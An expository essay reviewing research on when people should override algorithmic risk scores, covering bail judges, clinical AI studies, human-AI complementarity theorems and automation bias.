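Once the threshold is right, an override is justified if the new fact moves the patient's risk across it. If the threshold is 10%, discharging a man at 12% requires a fact that is only about 1.2 times as common among patients who don't have a heart attack as among those who do. For a man at 40%, the fact must be six times as common. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify discharging the man at 12%, but the hospital gains little by getting his case right because his risk was already close to the threshold.

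A person can also accept a prediction and still override the recommendation, because a risk score doesn't show what an action would change. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that some defendants would be rearrested whether or not they had to pay cash bail for their release. A judge with good reason to think a defendant is in this group can agree that the risk is high and still not require bail.

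### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova and colleagues measured the results of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges could disagree for any reason, and they rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

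A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she thinks it is wrong about who is risky. Only in the second case is she claiming to know better than the algorithm. To isolate that case, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. At a fixed release rate, overriding means swapping one defendant for another, and a swap helps if the person released is less risky than the person detained in his place.

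Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, which raises the problem of selective labels again. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues relied on judges receiving cases more or less at random within a shift. For all defendants at or below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people she released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in that group went free. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so they usually didn't have to extend the line far.

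They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Most judges, 69%, did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The last figure means that those judges tended to detain the safer defendants. Across the whole court, judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, the estimated rate is 14.7%, which implies that the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, which becomes about six points in the figure for the detained, so the claim that most judges were worse than random is much less certain than it sounds.

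The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The result was similar when they looked only at violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

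### What the better judges did differently

In 1954 Meehl wondered whether a clinician with a good record was reliably good or only the "momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of mediocre guessers. Angelova and colleagues tested this with judges by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After adjusting for statistical noise, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, so the differences between judges mostly lasted.

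The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm has a standard error of about six points, and the results for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the ones who did. To study how judges differed, Angelova and colleagues counted judges as "high-skill" if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of these "high-skill" judges probably did worse than the algorithm.

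The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The two groups did not differ reliably in experience, party or legal training, although former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. Angelova and colleagues built models of the judges, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and found that both groups treated the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way. The models of the two groups performed about equally, both slightly worse than the algorithm. In lens-model terms, the high-skill judges did better than their model because their departures from their usual policy tended to be right. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs because they tended to depart from it wrongly.

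Those departures probably came from facts that the algorithm didn't use. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, though these factors did predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also relied more on cash bail, while high-skill judges more often required supervision or addiction treatment. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on demographics such as race.

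Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while that of high-skill judges hardly changed. Usually, a different judge had released the person arrested. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct did not detectably fall. Such an arrest is rare and easy to verify, like a broken leg, but it is not about the defendants whose cases the judge decides next.

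These judges had little chance to learn anything special about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and almost never a prosecutor present. A doctor who has examined a patient knows far more that a score leaves out, so the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to such a doctor. Still, other fields have produced similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, and another in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification.

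### Why a randomized trial reached a different conclusion

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report early results from what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score in a real bail court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The early data covered 1,891 people.

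| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |

The score made almost no difference overall. A later paper from the same research programme, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), explains how to use such a trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. In the Dane County data, the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone led to worse decisions.

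That result is compatible with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. The Dane County comparison tested the score's recommendations as given, and these depend on a threshold that somebody chose. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless one considers a new crime very harmful. Angelova and colleagues avoided the effect of the threshold by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend bail for too many of them. In that case, the court should keep the ranking and raise the threshold.

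The judge in Dane County also had a police officer's account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the crime. Facts like these might justify an override, but the trial doesn't show which of them the judge used.

Judges are sometimes harsher than the score. Imai and colleagues (2026) analysed a Utah trial of 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files with no hearing. Judges who didn't see the score required cash bail for about 80% of the people who would have been released without bail under the score. Judges who saw it did so for about 72%, so most of the disagreement remained.

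The Utah judges may have known something that the score didn't capture. Among people whose scores called for release, and whose judges hadn't seen them, 14.0% of those given cash bail were rearrested for a new offence within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released. But a release recommendation covers a range of scores, so the people given bail may have had higher risk scores. Bail may also have changed what people did afterwards. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw figures can't show whether the judges were right.

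Even if the judges did pick out riskier people, the break-even rule makes their overrides hard to defend. Suppose 14% of the people required to post bail would have been rearrested if released without it, and bail prevented all of those rearrests. The judges would still have required bail unnecessarily from about six people for each person whose rearrest they prevented. That is worthwhile only if a rearrest is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. If bail prevents fewer rearrests, the ratio has to be higher.

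### When overrides have helped

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when a glitch had caused it to display an incorrect score, according to Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2020 paper *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The staff, who decided which calls to investigate, did not know about the glitch. The pattern held even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

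The staff had other information, including what the caller had alleged, so a score calculated from faulty data could look wrong to them. A wrong input is close to a true broken leg because it is usually rare, someone can check it, and the formula cannot allow for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have produced, so their result is good evidence that the staff noticed bad inputs, but much weaker evidence about whether they could improve on a correctly calculated score.

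Companies have much more data on overrides, because they find out every month how much they sold. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and a planner could then change it. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments did worse than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

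The difference between large and small adjustments fits Meehl's example. A planner who knows that a supermarket is about to run a promotion has a specific reason to raise the forecast a lot, while one who changes 100 to 103 may only feel that the number looks low.

For quantities, the break-even rule is that changing a forecast improves it only if actual sales fall beyond the midpoint between the old figure and the new one. Raising a forecast from 100 to 140 helps if sales exceed 120. The planner can therefore overestimate the effect of the promotion and still improve the forecast, as long as the change is less than twice what was needed.

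### Testing whether someone knows more than the formula

A hospital can test whether its doctors have useful knowledge that the formula lacks, even if the formula is more accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) describes a method. The hospital pairs patients whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so, then repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions at random within each pair. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than almost all of the shuffled ones, the doctors must have used information that isn't in the records.

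A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a doctor sees 40 pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical records. She keeps one and sends the other home, and exactly one of the two turns out to need urgent treatment. If she knew nothing beyond the records, she would keep the patient who needed treatment in about 20 pairs. If she did so in 28, chance would be a poor explanation, because 40 coin tosses produce 28 or more heads less than 1% of the time.

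Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors' admission decisions contained information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Passing the test is therefore not enough to justify overrides. The doctor with 15 true exceptions and 60 ordinary overrides might well pass it, and her hospital would still be better off if she stopped overriding. It would do better still if it also found out what she had noticed in the 15 exceptions. A radiology experiment cited by Angelova and colleagues also suggests that such contextual information can be valuable.

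The test may fail to detect real knowledge when there are few closely matched patients. If the matches are loose, doctors may appear to have knowledge that the formula lacks when they were only responding to differences the formula could also use. A bail court can't run the test in this simple form because it observes outcomes only for the defendants it releases, a problem known as selective labels.

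When there isn't enough data for a test, the setting gives some indication of whether anyone could have learned to judge such cases well. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, tried to settle their differences in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, which is why good poker players sometimes lose hands. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is right.

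Bail judges hardly meet the feedback condition. Even when they release a defendant, a missed court date may come months later, before another judge. An emergency doctor meets the condition for only some tasks. She sees within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, but she may never hear that a man she sent home had a heart attack the following week. Her hospital could tell her, but in the experiments Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, such feedback by itself brought no clear benefit.

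A doctor who keeps a man in hospital because of a blocked artery doesn't need trained intuition, since any colleague can check the report and see why it matters. The hospital can allow overrides of this kind from the first day. For overrides based on an impression, it should want evidence that the doctor's earlier ones were right often enough for their benefits to at least equal their harms. It can get that evidence only by recording each override and the reason for it.

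## When a combination can beat both the person and the algorithm

A doctor who overrides a score well makes better decisions than the score would on its own. If she also does better with the score than she would without it, she and the score have achieved complementarity, which some papers call synergy. The exact condition is

accuracy of the combination > the higher of the two separate accuracies.

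A combination that beats the person but not the algorithm is still an improvement for a hospital whose doctors now work alone. But the hospital would make fewer errors if it followed the algorithm alone.

### Counting who is right about which cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person and an algorithm each judge the same 1,000 cases without seeing the other's answer:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
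|---|---|---|
| Person right | 680 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 170 | 80 |

The algorithm alone gets 850 cases right, and the person alone gets 750. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 920 right, missing only the 80 that both got wrong.

That ceiling depends on how often the person and the algorithm err on the same cases, as well as on their separate accuracies. With scores of 750 for the person and 850 for the algorithm, the ceiling would be 850 if the person were right only when the algorithm was also right, and the person could add nothing. It would be 1,000 if they never made an error on the same case.

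People don't always know whether to trust the algorithm's answer or their own. Suppose this person accepts the algorithm's advice in 60% of the 170 cases where only the algorithm is right, and in 30% of the 70 cases where only she is right. She gains 102 correct answers in the first group and keeps 49 in the second, so the pair is right in 680 + 102 + 49 = 831 cases. That is more than the 750 she gets right alone, but fewer than the algorithm's 850.

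If she accepts a share *a* of the correct advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, the pair passes 850 when

170*a* − 70*b* > 100.

With *b* at 30%, she would have to accept more than 71% of the correct advice. With *a* at 60%, she would have to accept less than 3% of the wrong advice. Even if she never accepted wrong advice, she would need to accept 59% of the correct advice. Listening more often could therefore help her more than becoming more suspicious, because the algorithm can correct her in up to 170 cases and she can correct it in at most 70.

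These sums assume that the pair keeps any answer on which both agree, and that all errors are equally bad.

### Where each one is stronger

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types. Within a type, the person's average error is the same for every case, and so is the algorithm's. They assume that the combination's error on each type falls between the person's and the algorithm's, as it would if the person sometimes followed the algorithm and sometimes didn't. If the algorithm is better on every type, no such combination can beat it, because giving any weight to the person's judgment makes the result worse. The combination can beat both only if the person is better on some types and the algorithm is better on others.

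In the example, two types of patient are equally common. Loss measures error, so lower is better. In all three scenarios, the doctor's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50.

| Scenario | Type 1: doctor, algorithm | Type 2: doctor, algorithm | Weight on the doctor: type 1, type 2 | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
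| C | 1.15, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

In scenario A, the doctor relies on herself for the patients she judges least accurately, and the pair does worse than either would alone. In B, she usually relies on whichever of the two is better, but the pair still does worse than the algorithm alone. In C, she uses the algorithm exactly as in B, but the pair beats both because her strengths and the algorithm's differ more. If the doctor in B had always relied on the better of the two, the loss would have been about 0.43, so she too could have beaten the algorithm by better recognizing where it was weak.

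In scenario C, type 2 patients have a loss of 0.46 when the doctor uses the algorithm, compared with 0.35 when she decides alone. Donahue and colleagues found that when a system achieves complementarity, at least one group does worse than it would with the person alone. In their model, the doctor could avoid this only by completely ignoring the algorithm for the patients she judges better than the algorithm does. A court or hospital that reports a higher average accuracy should therefore also check which groups got worse decisions.

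### Why no fixed rule is safe

A hospital might hope to avoid relying on the doctor's sense of whom to trust. It could ask the doctor and the algorithm for a probability each and combine the two by a rule, such as averaging them or following whichever is further from 50%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule of this kind comes with a guarantee. An invented group of 100 patients shows what can go wrong:

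| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm assess the same 100 patients, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 80% to 50 patients, of whom 40 have the disease, and 40% to the other 50, of whom 20 have it. If each answers "yes" above 50%, each is right about 70 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, none of whom has the disease. One estimate for each of these patients is 80% and the other is 40%, so the average is 60% and the averaging rule wrongly answers "yes" for all 20. Overall, it is right about only 60 patients. Following the more confident party is also right about only 60.

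The hospital can learn from calibration how often each party is right, but not what it means when they disagree. If it had past records of both estimates and the outcomes, it would find that in this example, patients did not have the disease when the two disagreed. It could then answer "yes" only when both estimates were 80%, and it would be right for 80 patients.

The theorem applies when the outcome is yes or no, performance is measured by the share of correct answers, both parties are calibrated, and the rule uses only their stated probabilities. Under these conditions, any rule that is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party must in effect always follow the same party. The proof takes a pair of estimates on which the rule goes against the doctor and constructs a group of patients for whom that is a mistake. It constructs a second group in the same way from a pair on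 which the rule goes against the algorithm, then mixes the two groups so that the rule does worse than both the doctor and the algorithm.

The one exception is when a calibrated party gives exactly 0% or 100%, which the rule can safely follow. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because the cases where the two parties disagree may come mostly from the 5% where that prediction is wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and having the other step in only for obvious mistakes, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. Doctors are sometimes wrong when they feel certain, so this arrangement is only approximately safe.

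Peng and colleagues prove that these rules can fail, but don't show that they usually do. Majority votes beat single voters when the voters' errors are independent, as Condorcet showed for juries in 1785, but the errors of a doctor and an algorithm that read the same notes may not be independent. In the example, averaging makes the yes-or-no answers worse but slightly improves the probabilities, lowering the average squared error from 0.200 for each party alone to 0.192. Averaging is therefore less risky for a hospital that wants a well-informed probability than for one that wants a yes-or-no answer.

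### Whose errors get corrected

A doctor who decides case by case isn't following a fixed rule, since she can use facts that appear in neither probability. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what her decisions have to look like for the pair to beat both. Provided that she keeps every answer on which she and the algorithm agree, two conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

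- When the final decision follows the person against the algorithm, the person is right more often than not.
- When the final decision follows the algorithm against the person, the algorithm is right more often than not.

If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, only the first condition needs checking, which is the same as the break-even rule for overrides. In the invented example, the person rejected the algorithm's advice 117 times and was right 49 times (42%), so the pair was less accurate than the algorithm alone.

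She usually accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, which is how Campagner and colleagues define "appropriate reliance." The pair still did worse than the algorithm alone because, when they disagreed, the algorithm was right 170 times and she was right only 70 times.

Campagner and colleagues then look at seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from their published counts.

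| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Doctors gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
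| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

In the last three studies, doctors using AI did better than either doctors or AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors using it scored in between. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap," in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

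Their counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four failures, doctors rarely gave up a right answer because of the AI. They far more often kept a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected, so they overrode it too much. The AI also didn't dominate in two of the four studies, where it led by only three or four points.

Whether a combination beats both the person and the algorithm may depend largely on how often each is right when the other is wrong. Doctors in both the inflammation and colitis studies rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with, and the colitis doctors accepted somewhat more wrong advice. Yet only the colitis doctors, working with the AI, did better than both the AI alone and doctors alone. In the inflammation study, only the AI was right in 534 cases and only the doctor in 397. In the colitis study, only the AI was right in 519 cases and only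 the doctor in 635, so rejecting a similar share of correct advice did less damage.

All four studies that failed to show complementarity used a simulated AI, while both studies with real systems showed it. The largest gain, in the X-ray study, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 288 decisions. Those doctors also corrected 10 of the 14 answers that both they and the AI had got wrong, but changed 16 of the 177 that both had got right to wrong answers. Seeing the AI's output evidently made them look again, which can take a pair above the ceiling in the joint table but can also introduce new errors.

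### When both have seen the same evidence

The joint table records disagreements without explaining them. One source of disagreement is that the doctor and the AI have different facts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure how much the AI's output could reduce a doctor's expected losses, beyond what she already knows, if she used it perfectly. The benefit she actually gets is

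actual benefit = value of what the AI adds − loss from using it badly.

An AI can be much more or less useful to a doctor than it is alone. An accurate AI that has read the same notes as the doctor may add almost nothing, while an AI whose evidence never changes a decision on its own can be valuable when combined with the doctor's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disease affects 1% of patients and that treatment makes sense when the risk is above 10%. The doctor's examination multiplies a patient's odds of having the disease by five, which raises the risk to about 5%. Independent evidence from the AI multiplies the odds by five again, which raises the risk to about 20%. Either finding alone would leave the risk too low to justify treatment, but the two combined are enough.

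Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's answer as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts the person has already counted. Suppose another invented patient has a 5% risk of a heart attack before any tests. A blood result doubles the odds, so his doctor puts the risk at 9.5% and would send him home, because the threshold for keeping him in is 10%. The AI uses the same blood result and one more fact, which is slightly reassuring, and estimates 7.8%. The doctor should adopt that figure, since the AI has all her facts and one more. Instead, she sees that 7.8% is higher than the initial 5%, treats it as a second piece of bad news, and raises her estimate to 14%. She then keeps him in, even though the AI's extra fact lowered his risk.

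An informative signal can make a doctor's decisions worse if it leads her to count the blood result twice. Someone who combined evidence perfectly could never do worse by seeing more of it, because she could always ignore it.

What happens as AI improves depends, in Amin and colleagues' model, on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has:

- With little overlap, the doctor does better with the AI even if she uses it imperfectly.
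- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her worse, and the hospital should withhold it until a more capable one is available.
- With high overlap, the hospital should never give her the AI's advice. It should let her decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

In all three cases the AI alone eventually performs best, provided that doctors never get better at using it. The AI can't outperform a doctor who knows its answer and combines it well with facts of her own. The model covers one kind of mistake and doesn't predict when the AI alone would pull ahead. Still, the hospital can act on it by telling doctors which facts the score already includes. Separate research covers other reasons why people accept wrong advice.

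### What more than a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether a person and an algorithm together outperform both the person alone and the algorithm alone. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in performance in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

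| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better party | −0.23 |
| Same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| Same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. In creative tasks the combination beat both, but that gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The combination still did reliably better in creative tasks than in decisions, such as a diagnosis or a bail ruling. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

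Whether a combination beats both the person and the AI can depend on which of them is better at the task. In a study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, participants used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, with an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. On the reviews, participants scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

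Arithmetic explains some of it. Suppose the people and the AI made errors independently, and that in both tasks, when people disagreed with the AI's advice, they accepted it 60% of the time if it was correct and 30% of the time if it was wrong, as in the invented example. They would have scored 70% on the reviews and 83% on the birds. The real result for the reviews was close to this, but the result for the birds was much higher, at 90%, so Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation may also apply.

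The average also hides large differences between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the average of −0.23 mostly reflects that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and the gain they showed was too uncertain to rely on.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told people whether they or the AI had been right.

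| | Estimated *g* against the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback on outcomes | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation may help only if people can find out when a convincing one was wrong. That would explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations. But both estimates with feedback are compatible with no gain, and the one for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational.

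In three studies with data on each case, people learned to align with a better AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Aligning with a better AI brings a person up to its level. To do better than the AI, she has to learn where it fails, which takes much longer if it fails rarely. After 30 cases with an AI that is right 85% of the time, she will have seen about four or five errors.

### Whether AI alone will do better than doctors who use it

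In August 2026, the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took the pessimistic results further. Their essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that a doctor who supervises AI is likely to make its care worse. The argument has three premises:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
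2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who use it may lose their skills.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports a prediction that AI working alone will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

Simulations strongly support the first premise. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that was right about 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists working under identical conditions. A second AI program played the patients, using their real records. Some of the essay's comparisons are less careful. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct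 diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internists, but the internists saw only 302 of those cases.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay disputes, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the facts. The dispute is about patients who don't know which of their symptoms matter. Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, and the two sides disagree there about an Oxford study. In that study, AI diagnosed less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. One layperson described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache," a mistake the patient would have been unlikely to make.

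Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned the patients online and recommended treatment, then doctors saw the patients with access to the AI's recommendations. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Using real visits addresses the complaint about selected facts better than a simulation could, although the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes the limits of a similar comparison in virtual urgent care. That comparison covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. If a doctor has to treat those patients, the clinic is still combining human and algorithmic judgment, through deferral.

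Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "consistently better" means in the second premise. If AI is better on every type of case, the conclusion follows from Donahue and colleagues' model, because a doctor who sometimes follows the AI and sometimes her own judgment adds nothing. But the essay's evidence is about averages, and the conclusion doesn't follow from AI being better on average, even in one study after another. In the joint table, the algorithm is ten points better than the person, yet if the person accepted 80% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, the pair would still reach 865.

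That evidence does show that doctors have often failed to do this. The essay relies on Vaccaro and colleagues, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found doctors with AI no better than AI alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds an example in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors using it had 76%. If the doctors and GPT-4 read the same written cases, as is usual in such tests, they had nearly all the same information. Amin and colleagues would expect advice to be useless in that situation and AI alone to win. Chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best human-AI teams by 2017, is the extreme case, because the person and the AI can both see the whole board. But a doctor who has examined a patient often has facts that the AI lacks.

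Emanuel and his co-authors also treat old evidence unevenly. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The experiments behind Vaccaro and colleagues' result are mostly older still. Their age is only a limited problem, because people's habits with advice probably change more slowly than the models do. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, and that exception fits the theory well. According to Medical Economics, one of Emanuel's co-authors runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

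The argument relies mostly on its third premise. Suppose AI improves until the person in the joint table is the only one right in 10 cases instead of 70, while the AI is still the only one right in 170. Even if she caught all 10 of the AI's errors, she would have to reject less than 6% of the correct advice she disagreed with to beat it. The doctors in the seven clinical studies rejected between 19% and 84% of such advice. But a better model reduces the number of cases in which the doctor alone is right only if it can get the facts she was using, and better reasoning can't supply a report from another hospital that nobody has uploaded.

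John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, answered the essay by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, Axios reports. Wachter argues that patients will still value what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. These may be good reasons to keep a doctor involved, but they aren't evidence that her overrides make the decision more accurate. The hospital with the chest-pain score can look for that evidence in its joint table if it records the doctor's judgment both before and after she sees the score.

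## How people use the advice an algorithm gives them

A doctor who sees an algorithm's score can err by following it when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Psychologists first studied these errors separately, the first among people using computers in simulated cockpits and the second among people who refused to rely on formulas when making forecasts. More recent experiments suggest that professionals make both errors, and that the same radiologist can give an algorithm too little weight and still count the evidence behind its prediction twice.

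### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Suppose a clerk mistypes the age of the man with chest pain, so his score comes out at 4%. The doctor makes this error if she sends him home even though his real age is on the chart in front of her. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt her. This happens if the hospital's software usually highlights abnormal blood results but misses his, and the doctor doesn't read the figure herself.

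A doctor can follow advice that turns out to be wrong without being biased. Suppose a score puts a man at low risk of a heart attack. The score is right for 95% of patients like him, the doctor has checked what went into it, and nothing in her examination contradicts it. Sending him home is then a reasonable decision, even if he has a heart attack that night. To find out whether a doctor relied on the score too much, a hospital has to ask what she knew and what she could easily have checked. Reviewing only the cases that ended badly won't answer this, because the same habits also produced the cases that ended well.

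A person can also give the same wrong answer as an algorithm without having got it from the algorithm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. In 93 readings, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. But in 81 of those, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

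Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Participants flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, and the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce a problem, people who had it were more likely to miss the problem than people who had only the gauges. People also often followed the computer's recommendations when the gauges contradicted them. They could see the correct information throughout, so a lack of information can't explain these errors.

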